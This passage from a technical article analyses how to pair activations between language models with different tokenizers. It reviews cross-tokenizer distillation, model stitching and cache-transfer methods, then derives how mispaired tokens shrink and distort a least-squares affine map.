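Chen, Liu and colleagues also report "sequence alignment rates" of roughly 30% to 90% between tokenizers. These rates measure how many tokens two tokenizations of a sentence have in common, averaged over 3,000 examples, not the share of texts that can be aligned. In the invented example, the only common token is "In", yet three of the four target tokens end at a shared boundary. The lowest rate among their teacher–student pairs, 31.5% for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2-0.5B, is surprisingly low for mostly English text. Perhaps the count treated the same token as different when one tokenizer wrote its leading space differently.

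### Windows of equal text

Newer methods use the windows between shared boundaries, which are already familiar from text matching. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, compare the probability that each model gives to a whole window. In the example, the source's probability for the window " 1989" is

p(" ") · p("198") · p("9"),

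with each factor conditioned on the tokens before it, and the target's is simply p(" 1989"). The method, known as ALM, pushes these two numbers together. It doesn't compare other possible continuations, because there are infinitely many.

Minixhofer and colleagues point out that a token can reveal something about the text after it, which also complicates activation pairs. If the number in the example had a fifth digit, the source tokenizer's three-digit rule would have put that digit in the same token as "9", so the token "9" shows that the number is over, while " 1989" may not. The two models therefore have slightly different information even at a shared boundary. A map from source to target can ignore the extra information, but a map from target to source can't supply it.

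ALM reduces this difference by multiplying the window's probability by the probability that the next token starts with a space or another character that ends a word. The correction substantially improved ALM's results, but it works on probabilities and has no obvious equivalent for activations.

An optional part of ALM comes very close to fitting an activation map. It adds the loss

Σ ‖h_T − proj(h_S)‖,

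where h_T and h_S are teacher and student activations at the ends of matching windows, and proj is a learned function that converts the student's dimension to the teacher's. (Taken literally, their indices may point to the token just after each window, where the two models can have read different text. They presumably mean the last token.) Minixhofer and colleagues found this loss particularly useful in some cases where both models had the same architecture.

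The student changes during distillation, so a low loss shows only that it can learn to resemble the teacher. An affine map between two frozen models must be fitted to their existing activations.

### Learned attention between two models

DSKD, short for Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation, has a version that learns the alignment. Tsiapali, Do and Knill (2026), in *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models*, took this version apart to see what the alignment does. Its steps from teacher to student are:

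1. At each position, it joins the embeddings of the current token and the next token into one vector. It does this for both models.
2. A learned projection turns the student's vectors into queries, the rows of a matrix Q. The teacher's vectors, after normalization, are the keys, the rows of K.
3. It computes A = softmax(QKᵀ/√(2d)), where d is the teacher's dimension. Row i of A contains the weights that student position i gives to all teacher positions, and they add up to 1.
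4. It projects the teacher's final activations, with the next token's embedding added, into the student's space and averages them with these weights.
5. The student's output layer turns the averages into predictions, which the training compares with the student's own predictions and with the real next tokens.

The method does the same in the other direction. If the teacher in the example is the source, the vector for the student's " 1989" is a weighted average over all six source tokens, ideally with most of the weight on " ", "198" and "9".

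Tsiapali and colleagues tested how much the learned attention weights matter. They distilled Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion parameters) into GPT-2 (124 million) on about 11,000 instructions and scored the student's answers by their overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L). One variant replaced the attention with equal weights on all teacher tokens in the same window. Another kept the attention but restricted it to the window.

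| Training | Average ROUGE-L over five test sets |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 15.32 |
| Edit distance | 15.86 |
| DSKD, learned attention | 18.49 |
| DSKD, equal weights within each window | 18.51 |
| DSKD, attention restricted to each window | 18.08 |

The learned alignment did no better than windows computed from character offsets. The paper still favors attention for large training runs because finding the windows at every step takes more computation, but for a fixed set of texts the windows could be computed once and stored. The paper's formula for equal weights applies softmax to a table of ones and zeros, which would leave some weight on positions outside the window, but it describes the result as strictly local, so the code presumably masks those positions.

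Heat maps of the weights show that the attention mostly falls on the right windows but becomes noisy when tokens repeat, especially numbers. This is probably because the weights are based on embeddings. Two occurrences of "9" followed by the same token have nearly identical keys wherever they are in the text, whereas their end offsets always differ.

### Methods that produce no pairs

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, so it doesn't need to match vocabulary entries. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, and the student gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 20%, the loss on these two tokens is zero.

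Sorting doesn't determine which positions correspond. According to Yang and colleagues, the published version of ULD compares the first position with the first, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter sequence ends. This is the same rule that fails for activations. Hou and colleagues compared ULD with an extended version that first groups tokens into windows. The first four rows below give average accuracy on mathematics and code in percent, and the last gives the success rate on ALFWorld, which consists of simulated household tasks.

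| Teacher and student | Before distillation | ULD | ULD with windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B and Phi-4-mini | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 27.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-235B and Granite-4.1-8B | 51.3 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B (ALFWorld) | 10.7 | 1.4 | 24.5 |

Windows helped a lot in three cases and made little difference to the average in the other two. Granite and Phi use almost the same number of tokens for the same answers, so their position numbers probably diverge less. With the 235-billion-parameter teacher, windows raised mathematics scores by 6 points and lowered code scores by 9. On ALFWorld, ULD left the student far worse than before, which is the clearest sign of how much damage wrong positions can do.

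Byte-level methods instead compute exactly what the teacher's prediction implies for the student's tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that matches the start of the teacher token's bytes.

Suppose the four-token model is the teacher, and after "In" it assigns 60% probability to " 1989" and 40% to " 1990". The six-token student encodes the space before each year as a separate token, so its first target is a space with probability 100%. After the space, its target is "198" with probability 60% and "199" with probability 40%. Both targets come from the teacher's single prediction after "In".

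This works because a token's probability also determines the probability of its beginning. Activations don't have this property. The teacher has no token boundary after the space, so it has no activation there to pair with the student's. The method can supervise more than 99% of the student's positions, but activation pairs still exist only at the shared boundaries.

### Why benchmark scores don't rank the position rules

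The published comparisons contradict each other too much to pick the best distillation method and use its position rule for pairing. In Tsiapali and colleagues' tests, DSKD beat training without a teacher by three points. But when Minixhofer and colleagues moved Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2's tokenizer, DSKD scored 51.1 on average and training without a teacher scored 55.7. ALM did best in that test with 58.6, but Zhang and colleagues found that, with all three of their teachers, it did worse than ordinary training.

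How a method treats positions also explains little of the variation in scores. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same offset-based alignment, but with a Qwen teacher and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the average scores still ranged from 29.2 to 33.8. In Tsiapali and colleagues' experiments, changing the divergence D raised DSKD's score from 16.4 to 18.5, while replacing its attention with fixed windows changed the score by 0.02.

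### Coverage against reliability

In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou and colleagues asked whether a student learns more when the teacher supervises more positions. Their basic method uses only one-to-one windows, which cover most of the student's tokens. At each of these positions, it keeps only the tokens in both vocabularies, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and compares the teacher's and student's distributions using KL divergence.

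Discarding the other vocabulary entries has very little effect. On average, the shared tokens held at least 99.7% of the teacher's probability and 99.0% of the student's, even for Granite and Phi, whose vocabularies overlap least. Using only the 16 shared tokens to which the student assigned the highest probability still produced at least 96% of the improvement. The basic method beat the strongest of four other cross-tokenizer methods by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on each pair of models.

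Hou and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses to find out why accuracy fell when they added the remaining windows. Each gradient gives the direction in which its loss would change the student. A cosine of 1 between the gradients means they have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

For two of the three pairs, the cosine stayed between −0.02 and 0.07. For reference, the cosine between gradients from two random halves of the one-to-one positions started above 0.95 and fell to between 0.2 and 0.25. The added windows therefore pushed the student in a direction unrelated to the main loss. Their relative strength also grew at least sixfold during training.

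The evidence is weaker for Granite and Qwen. The cosine started at −0.36, a real conflict, but by step 60 even the two halves of the one-to-one positions had a cosine of only 0.05.

The added loss, rather than the windows, may still be the problem. This loss was a squared difference between log-probabilities, unlike the loss at one-to-one positions. Yang and colleagues' method, CSD, uses the same kind of loss at every position and also compares alternatives to the observed text. If the student has a single token "120" that the teacher splits into "1", "2" and "0", CSD compares all the numbers from 120 to 129.

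With a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, raising the weight of these windows from 1 to 5 improved CSD's average from 32.9 to 33.8, and a weight of 20 gave 33.9. The change affected only 1.8% of the windows, but many of them were presumably numbers, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 19.7% to 23.2%. Without a run at weight zero, these results don't show that including the windows is better than leaving them out, but they do suggest that the windows contain useful information that a poor loss can fail to use.

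Exact alignment can also hurt the student's performance. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that when they supervised positions containing only whitespace, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9% for one pair of models. Tokenizers group spaces differently, so the student was learning how the teacher's tokenizer splits indentation. These positions made up about 3.5% of the aligned positions in the code data, and excluding them prevented the collapse.

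For activation pairs, the whitespace result matters more than the result about longer windows. A map doesn't multiply probabilities over a window, so Hou and colleagues' result is not a good reason to discard longer windows. But near the last layer, an activation inside indentation encodes a prediction of how many spaces the next token will contain, which depends on the tokenizer. Anyone mapping late layers on program code should score indentation positions separately.

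### What an affine map can borrow

The equal-text windows carry over directly. The looser rules carry over less well, because distillation tolerates errors that least squares doesn't.

In most of these methods, the student also trains on the real next token, which partly corrects errors from mismatched teacher positions. Zhang and colleagues' nearest-boundary rule sometimes matches tokens that end at different characters. Their students still averaged 26.9% to 27.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 26.7% for a student with a same-tokenizer teacher (though the teachers differed in other ways too). Weighting tokens equally within a window is also imprecise. In the example, half of the vector for " Kowal" comes from "alski", where the source model has already read the end of the name. A least-squares fit learns only from the pairs, so every wrong pair adds error to the map.

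With learned attention, DSKD's output is close to an ordinary affine map of one source token's activation if all the weight in row i falls on that token. Otherwise, the output can combine several positions, and the published equations contain no mask against positions later in the text. The weights also depend on the target model's own tokens, and the input includes the embedding of the next token. Any of these could explain why a joined model predicts well, so good predictions wouldn't show that an affine map is enough.

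A researcher could separate these effects by first fitting an affine map on pairs from shared boundaries. A second model would add attention, restricted to source tokens that end at or before the target token, and would use no next-token embeddings. If it does much better than the affine map on new text at the same shared boundaries, the single source activation was missing information that is stored at earlier positions in the source model. Restoring the later positions and the next-token embeddings would then show how much of DSKD's performance comes from access to upcoming text.

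## Joining the models at run time when their tokens differ

A researcher fitting a map can discard the positions where two tokenizers disagree. In the text "In 1989 Kowalski", the strict rule drops the target token " Kowal", leaving one fewer training pair. A joined model, in which the source's first layers feed the target's last layers, can't skip that token so easily. The target's layers need a vector at character 13 to predict what follows " Kowal", and the source has none there.

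### What the target's later layers need

At each position, a layer's attention computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to that point and adds up their values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query.

The target's later layers therefore need a vector at the current position and at every earlier one. If the position at character 13 stayed empty, the model couldn't predict "ski", and later tokens couldn't attend to " Kowal". Losing " Kowal" may matter little to later tokens, because the vector at the end of the name usually represents the whole name by the middle layers. A badly mapped vector could do more damage than a missing one, since every later token can attend to it.

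The target's layers also need position information. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key inside every attention layer by an angle that depends on the position number. Whoever runs these layers can therefore choose the position numbers. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so a vector mapped into GPT-2 must already contain the position. A source model with rotary encoding may not represent position in the same way.

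Transferring a steering vector or a probe avoids most of these problems. A steering vector is one fixed direction, so the target can run entirely on its own tokens while a program adds the mapped vector to its activations. A probe needs only the activation it classifies, and no later layers run on the result. Token boundaries still matter if the probe was trained at particular positions, such as the last token of a name. Gorbett and Jana's joined model also needs no earlier positions, because it uses only the target's output layer.

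### Running the target on the source's tokens

The simplest solution is to keep the source's positions, so in the example the target's later layers get six vectors instead of four. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) joined language models this way in *Generalization from Starvation*, later retitled *Investigating Representation Universality*. They trained a linear layer between the two frozen models on next-token loss, using data from the Pile, a large public text collection.

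The joined model ends with the target's output layer, so it predicts target tokens. But after "In 198", for example, the target's normal tokenization has no next token, because the text breaks off inside " 1989". Baek and colleagues tokenize the remaining text with the target's tokenizer and use the first token as the label. If the target's vocabulary also contains "1989", "9" and "al", the example gives these labels:

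| Source has read | Remaining text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "In" | " 1989 Kowalski" | " 1989" |
| "In " | "1989 Kowalski" | "1989" |
| "In 198" | "9 Kowalski" | "9" |
| "In 1989" | " Kowalski" | " Kowal" |
| "In 1989 Kow" | "alski" | "al" |

The rule gives every source position a label, so training needs no activation pairs. But some labels overlap, so the joined model has to predict the year, or part of it, three times, while the target on its own predicts it once. Labels such as "9" and "al" only continue a word that has already started and may be easier to predict than average. The target also rarely has to predict "1989" after a separate space. These differences make the joined model's loss hard to compare with the target's own.

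The cross-family experiment joined the first 60% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's layers to the last 40% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. The published sample is two fluent, slightly repetitive sentences asking for help with banners and flags for a homecoming event. Baek and colleagues describe their joined models as slightly worse than the originals at generating text, measured by loss on 2,000 test texts. That summary also covers pairs within the Pythia and OPT families, where both models use the same tokenizer. One short sample shows that the cross-family combination can produce English, but gives little evidence of how much worse it is than the original models.

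The loss curves show that the embedding layer was extremely hard to connect to any other part of a model. Middle layers connected reasonably well, but results got worse again towards the final layers. Baek and colleagues attribute this to models first converting tokens into concepts and then, in the late layers, shifting to predicting the next token.

Different tokenizers would probably make the two ends harder to join, since both deal with individual tokens. But if the pattern also holds within one family, tokenization can't be its main cause. One of the paper's successful joins connects layers 0 to 15 of Pythia-410M to layers 2 to 23 of Pythia-1.4B. Baek and colleagues infer that middle layers still contain information about individual tokens. Another possibility, which Hernandez and colleagues raised about image networks, is that a layer trained on the loss finds an unusual input that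 happens to work.

### The cost of foreign token boundaries

In this design, Llama's later layers run on Mistral's token boundaries. Mistral-7B's vocabulary is about a quarter the size of Llama 3's, so Llama usually receives more positions than its own tokenizer would produce, some of them inside words that its tokenizer would keep whole. The linear layer acts on each position separately, so it can't merge "198" and "9" into one vector.

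The harm may be modest at 60% depth, where the source model has probably combined most words at their last tokens. A researcher could estimate it by running Llama alone on text split at Mistral's token boundaries, wherever Llama's vocabulary contains the pieces, and measuring the increase in loss, which would come entirely from the boundaries. Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar test with split country names, but in that test Llama's own early layers also had to process the unusual pieces. In a joined model, Mistral's layers process them instead, and the pieces are normal tokens for Mistral.

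During generation, the joined model outputs target tokens but takes source tokens as input, so after each step a program has to decode the new token and tokenize the text again with the source's tokenizer. Suppose the text so far is "In 1989 Kowal", and the last two source tokens are " Kow" and "al". If the model then produces "ski", the tokenizer replaces "al" with "alski", and the program has to discard the vectors it has already computed for "al".

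### Keeping the target's own tokens

The alternative is to keep the target's four positions and find a source vector for each. The target's layers then run on their usual token boundaries, but the position at 13 needs a substitute vector. Gorbett and Jana's rule can't supply one during generation because it requires text that hasn't been generated yet, and the earlier-token rule gives a vector that doesn't include "al".

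A program could also give the source only the text up to character 13. The source's tokenizer then has to end a token there, for instance by cutting the name into " Kow" and "al". This takes little extra compute, because the source only has to process "al" again and can reuse its computation for the earlier text.

The resulting vector is computed from exactly the right text, but it may still lead the target to predict the wrong next token. In the source's training data, "Kowalski" always ended in the token "alski", so the source gives "ski" a low probability after " Kow" and a separate "al", while the target predicts "ski" after " Kowal". This conflict should matter most near the last layer.

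### Adding to the target's memory in Cache-to-Cache

Models store the keys and values of earlier positions so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token. When a model generates text, this store, the KV cache, is its only access to what it has already read. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let a source model add information to a target model's cache. Both models read the prompt, and a trained network called a fuser combines their caches. With Cₙ for the target's cache at layer n and Cˢ for the source's cache at the matched layer, the new cache is

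Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Cˢ),

where Fₙ is the fuser for that layer. The target keeps its own cache, so it has an entry at every position even where the source's contribution is poor.

The fuser needs one source token for each target token. Fu and colleagues decode each target token separately and encode the resulting string with the source's tokenizer. If this gives several source tokens, they keep the longest, though they also tried keeping the first. The fixed markers of a chat template carry no message text, so the researchers pad the shorter template with padding tokens until both have the same length.

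In the example, " 1989" becomes " ", "198" and "9", and the rule keeps "198". " Kowal" presumably becomes " Kow" and "al", and the rule keeps " Kow". In both cases, the rule drops the last piece, where the source model would have processed the whole target token. Pairing methods usually choose that piece.

The problem may be worse than a badly chosen vector, because information may be missing from the source model's input. Tokens encoded separately, such as "ski", may not occur in the source's normal tokenization of the sentence, so its input is apparently the chosen tokens. That input would then be "In198 Kowski", and the year could not be recovered from it at any position.

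The two selection rules gave identical alignments for more than 80% of sequences. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice matters little. But the overlap doesn't show how often text is lost, because both rules drop tokens and can keep the same one.

### How much the source adds

Fu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B as the target. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over their four sets of multiple-choice questions:

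| Source | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B itself | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

Llama raised accuracy by almost 10 points, but so did a second copy of the target. Most of that gain could therefore come from training the fuser rather than from anything Llama contributed. Qwen2.5, which uses practically the same tokenizer as the target, helped slightly more. Dropped tokens could explain that difference, but Qwen2.5 also scored higher than Llama on all four tests on its own.

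Another experiment replaced the target's cache with the converted source cache. With Qwen2.5 as the source, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Adding the fused cache to the target's own gave 44.9%, even without the final design's layer selection. Since the tokenizers matched, mispaired tokens can't explain the failure. Cache-to-Cache works across families partly because the target also processes the text directly.

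*Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixes two models' caches with fixed weights, so it needs no training. Averaging two cache entries only makes sense if both represent the same text, and the method works with models that share a tokenizer and cache dimensions. The paper leaves transfers such as Qwen to Llama for future work.

### Attending to source tokens by character span

Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, build the target's whole cache from the source's. Their method, SwaT, uses a small transformer, the mapper, with about 300 million weights. The source reads a document, the mapper produces a cache for the target, and the target answers a question without running its own layers on the document. The mapper works in these steps:

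1. It tokenizes the document with the target's tokenizer and looks up the target's embedding for each token. This fixes the number of positions.
2. At each target position, it attends to earlier target positions and to the source's keys and values, after removing the source's rotary encoding from the keys. Each of its seven to nine blocks uses a different group of source layers.
3. It converts the result into keys and values for the corresponding target layers and applies the target's rotary encoding at the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

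A mask determines which source tokens are available to each target token. If source token i covers the characters from aᵢˢ up to bᵢˢ, and target token j those from aⱼᵀ up to bⱼᵀ, then token j may attend to token i only if

bᵢˢ ≤ bⱼᵀ.

This is the same condition as in the pairing rule that takes the last source token ending at or before the target token. But here the mapper can use all the source tokens that satisfy it, instead of only the last.

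Each source token also needs a position on the target's scale. SwaT takes the token's midpoint, mᵢ = (aᵢˢ + bᵢˢ)/2, and finds the last target token j that starts at or before it. The position is

pᵢ = max(0, j + clip((mᵢ − aⱼᵀ)/(bⱼᵀ − aⱼᵀ)) − ½),

where clip limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. The fraction measures how far into the target token the midpoint lies. Subtracting ½ puts a source token with exactly the same span at exactly position j.

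The target's " 1989" is token 1, counting from 0, and covers characters 2 to 7. The source's "198" covers 3 to 6, so its midpoint is 4.5, halfway through the target token, and its position is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The midpoint of "9" is 6.5, which gives 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. The full example looks like this:

| Source token | Characters | Position | Target tokens that can attend to it |
|---|---|---|---|
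| "In" | 0 to 2 | 0.0 | all four |
| " " | 2 to 3 | 0.6 | " 1989", " Kowal", "ski" |
| "198" | 3 to 6 | 1.0 | " 1989", " Kowal", "ski" |
| "9" | 6 to 7 | 1.4 | " 1989", " Kowal", "ski" |
| " Kow" | 7 to 11 | 1.83 | " Kowal", "ski" |
| "alski" | 11 to 16 | 2.67 | "ski" |

Rotary encoding works with fractional positions because an angle can take any value. No source token is dropped, and the mapper can use all three pieces of " 1989". At " Kowal", the source still can't supply "al", but the mapper also receives the target's embedding of " Kowal" and can get the missing letters from it.

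### Results across ten pairs of models

Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained mappers for ten pairs of models from different families and tested them on 17 benchmarks. Retention is the target model's score with the converted cache divided by its score when it processes the text directly. The table gives the mean retention over the benchmarks.

| Source | Target | Mean retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | 92.2% |
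| Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 2 9B | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | 98.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Llama 3.2 11B | 99.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ministral 3 14B | 102.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3 8B | 103.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | 104.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Granite 3.3 8B | 108.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | SmolLM3 3B | 143.2% |

These figures overstate how well the transfer works. On MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts, SmolLM3 scored 11.5 when it read the text itself and 43.3 with the converted cache. That counts as 378% retention and raises the mean. Training also included examples from nine of the benchmarks, so the mapper may also have steered the target toward the kind of answer that scores well on each test.

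Results on the eight benchmarks left out of training are less affected by this. For the mapping from Qwen 3 4B to Llama 3 8B, the average score rose from 63.3 to 65.1 on the nine benchmarks used in training and fell from 69.9 to 66.0 on the other eight. That loss of about four points is small for a target whose layers never processed the text. The weakest results were on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with retention below 75% for seven of the ten pairs. Alabdulkareem and colleagues point out that MATH-500 requires a different answer format from the mathematics in the training data.

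The mapper is a language-processing network that receives the text, so it could in principle extract much of the information itself. Two experiments suggest that information does come from the source model. In the first, Qwen 3 4B processed Chinese exam questions for Llama 3 8B, using a mapper trained only on English. Llama scored 51.2% alone and 65.1% with Qwen's cache, which closes three quarters of the gap to Qwen's own score of 69.7%.

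In the second, Gemma 3 4B looked at an image and wrote a caption, and the mapper converted only the cache entries for the caption. Granite 3.3 8B, which can't process images, answered 41.6% of questions about the images correctly with the converted entries and 21.1% when it read the caption as text. Some of the difference comes from training on question answering, since a mapper from Gemma to itself also raised Gemma's score, but the increase from 34.2% to 37.4% is too small to explain a gain of 20 points.

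### Why SwaT's success says little about affine maps

An affine map receives only one source vector. SwaT's mapper combines many source tokens and layers, and it also has access to the target's tokens. For each position, it can locate the relevant pieces of a word, however the source tokenizer split them, and add information they lack.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested some of these choices when mapping from Qwen 3 4B to Llama 3 8B. Replacing the character spans with Cache-to-Cache's token alignment lowered the average score by 3.2 points. Replacing the transformer with a simpler network, apparently one that converts each attention head separately, lowered it by 14.7 points. On these mostly English tests, the kind of mapper mattered more than the rule for matching tokens.

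Training mattered even more. The full method trains the mapper first to reproduce the target's real cache, then on the target's next-token loss. Dropping either stage lowered the score by 37 points. Least squares corresponds roughly to the first stage, so a map fitted only to activation pairs may do badly at run time even if all its pairs are correct.

The most direct comparison is with an earlier linear method designed to convert caches between models of the same family. Alabdulkareem and colleagues added token alignment to it so it could also run across families. All three transfers start from Qwen 3 4B, and the scores are averages over the 17 benchmarks.

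| Target | Linear map | SwaT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5 | 63.5 |

The linear map's score drops by 19 points between the two Qwen targets, although both use practically the same tokenizer as the source, so mismatched tokens can have contributed only to the further drop of about 10 points with Llama, which is also from a different model family. The targets also differ in ability, so neither drop measures the quality of the map alone.

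A linear map between residual streams could do better than this comparison suggests, because its task is easier in one respect. It converts the vectors at a single layer, and the target's later layers compute their own keys and values from them, whereas a cache map has to be accurate at every layer.

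## How wrong pairs distort an affine map

We can calculate how wrong pairs affect an affine map if we make a few assumptions. The effect depends on how many pairs are wrong and which ones.

### Random errors

Suppose the activations of both models have an average of zero (subtracting the averages achieves this) and that correct pairs follow

y = Wx + ε.

Here W is the best linear map and ε is the part of the target activation that no linear map can predict from x. Now replace the target activation in a random fraction α of the pairs with one from an unrelated text. Least squares computes its matrix from two covariances:

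Ŵ = Cov(y, x) Cov(x, x)⁻¹.

The source activations stay the same, so Cov(x, x) does too. The unrelated pairs add nothing to Cov(y, x) on average, which leaves only the contribution of the correct pairs, (1 − α)W Cov(x, x). The result is

Ŵ = (1 − α)W.

With 10% wrong pairs, every mapped vector has the right direction but only 90% of its proper length. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't change this.

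The effect on the score depends on where the wrong pairs are. Let R be the explained variance of W on correct pairs. A map cW, tested on data in which a fraction β of the pairs is wrong, scores

R · [2c(1 − β) − c²].

The table shows the factor in brackets, which is the score relative to an experiment with perfect pairs.

| Share of wrong pairs | Only in the fitting data: 1 − α² | Only in the test data: 1 − 2α | In both: (1 − α)² |
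|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Random errors therefore hurt the measured score far more than the map itself. When 10% of pairs are wrong, the score falls by 1% if the errors are only in the fitting data and by 20% if they are only in the test data. Shrinking the map by 10% adds only a small squared error, but on a wrong test pair even the correct map does worse than always returning the average. The shrunken map also scores slightly higher than the correct one on corrupted test data (0.81 against 0.80), so choosing between maps by this score can favour the worse one.

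These errors can also reverse a comparison between model pairs. Suppose two models share a tokenizer and the map between them has an explained variance of 0.60. A second pair of models would reach 0.70 with perfect pairing, but 10% of its activation pairs are wrong, so it scores 0.57 and looks less similar. Cleaning only the test data would raise the second score to 0.69, so if time is short, it makes sense to check the test pairs first.

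The formula comes close to a result from outside language models. Slawski, Ben-David and Li (2019), in *A Two-Stage Approach to Multivariate Linear Regression with Sparsely Mismatched Data*, predicted the temperatures of 46 US cities in the even-numbered months from those in the odd-numbered months. After they shuffled the records of 10 cities, the explained variance fell from about 0.73 to about 0.4. Multiplying 0.73 by (1 − α)², with α = 10/46, gives 0.45.

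The formulas assume that wrong targets are unrelated to the source activations, that they have the same average and covariance as the right ones, and that errors are equally common in all kinds of text. They also assume many pairs per unknown. With few pairs, the random contributions of the wrong pairs don't cancel, so they add noise to the map as well as shrinking it.

### When normalization removes the shrinkage

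With the averages put back, the map's output is

(1 − α)ŷ + αȳ,

where ŷ is the output of the correct map and ȳ is the average target activation. At α = 0.1, every mapped vector is 90% the right answer and 10% the average.

Llama and Qwen models normalize a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates, so multiplying the whole vector by 0.9 doesn't change the result. Normalization therefore removes the shrinkage completely if the average activation is zero and normalization is the first operation applied to the mapped vector. If the average activation is far from zero, it remains mixed into the vector after normalization.

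In the middle of a model, normalization only partly corrects the shrinkage. Each layer normalizes a copy of the residual stream for its own computation, then adds its output to the original stream, which is still 10% too short. The layer's contribution is therefore about 11% too large relative to the rest of the stream. Only the final normalization, directly before the output layer, can remove the shrinkage entirely.

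If the mapped vectors are taken after that final step, nothing removes the shrinkage. If the average is zero, the scores of all possible next tokens shrink by 10%, which makes the model's predictions slightly less confident but leaves their order unchanged. Gorbett and Jana always pick the most probable token, so this shrinkage wouldn't change their generated text, but it would still lower explained variance.

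### Pairs that are off by one token

Pairing errors are rarely random. The looser offset rules and the Llama offset fault pair an activation with a neighbour of its true partner, and neighbouring activations resemble each other. Suppose a fraction α of the source activations xₜ get the target activation one token too late, yₜ₊₁. If ε is unrelated to the source activations at nearby positions, least squares gives

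Ŵ = W[(1 − α)I + αΓΣ⁻¹],

where I is the identity matrix, Σ is Cov(xₜ, xₜ), and Γ is the covariance between adjacent positions, Cov(xₜ₊₁, xₜ).

The added term affects some directions much more than others. In the simplest case, a direction in the source's space has correlation ρ between adjacent positions and is unrelated to all other directions. The map then shrinks along it by the factor

1 − α(1 − ρ).

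A direction that represents the language of the text hardly changes from one token to the next, so ρ is close to 1 and the map stays nearly correct. But ρ is close to 0 for a direction that represents the current token, because it changes with each token, and pairing an activation with a neighbouring token's is then as bad as pairing it with a random token's.

The next table assumes that a fault has shifted every pair by one token (α = 1). Scores are again relative to perfect pairing.

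| Correlation between neighbours (ρ) | Factor applied to the map | Score on shifted test pairs | Score on correct test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

If most of the variance is along directions in which activations change slowly from token to token, a map can score well even if every pair used to fit it was wrong. It would reproduce the topic and language of the text but not the individual tokens.

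Two studies suggest that slow-changing content is a large part of real activations. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each activation from two pretrained models as a combination of the activations before it. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that is due to geometry, because 500 vectors can capture part of almost any vector in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The figure also doesn't show how much the previous token alone would explain.

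In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between activations at two positions, after centring and rescaling them. For embeddings, this similarity roughly measures how much more often than chance the same token occurs at both positions. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing features that stay active over long stretches of text reduced it.

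Off-by-one errors are therefore probably easiest to notice in the first layers and hardest in deep ones. The slow decline also means that pairing by position number can still score above zero. Even when the paired positions are 24 tokens apart in the text, the topic is usually the same, and the map can capture that.

A researcher can test how sensitive a score is to wrong pairs by deliberately shifting correct pairs by one token and refitting the map. If the score hardly falls, it can't detect such errors. A stricter score replaces the average ȳ in the formula for explained variance with a prediction of each target activation from the previous one. The map then scores above zero only if it beats that prediction, which is hard to do without information about the current token.

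The formula for Ŵ doesn't fully cover Gorbett and Jana's rule, because a source activation that reflects text beyond its paired target token is correlated with ε, which adds another term to the map.

### Errors concentrated in numbers and names

Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose numbers account for 5% of the pairs and 5% of the variance, and 60% of the numbers are paired with the activation of an unrelated number. If all other pairs are correct, only 3% of all pairs are wrong.

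If both models represent numbers in directions that ordinary words don't use, the map shrinks those directions to 40% of their proper length and leaves the others intact. On correct test pairs, the map then scores only 64% as high on numbers as it would with perfect pairing, but 98% as high on average over all text. If numbers shared all their directions with ordinary words, the correct pairs would outweigh the wrong ones and the damage would be small. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

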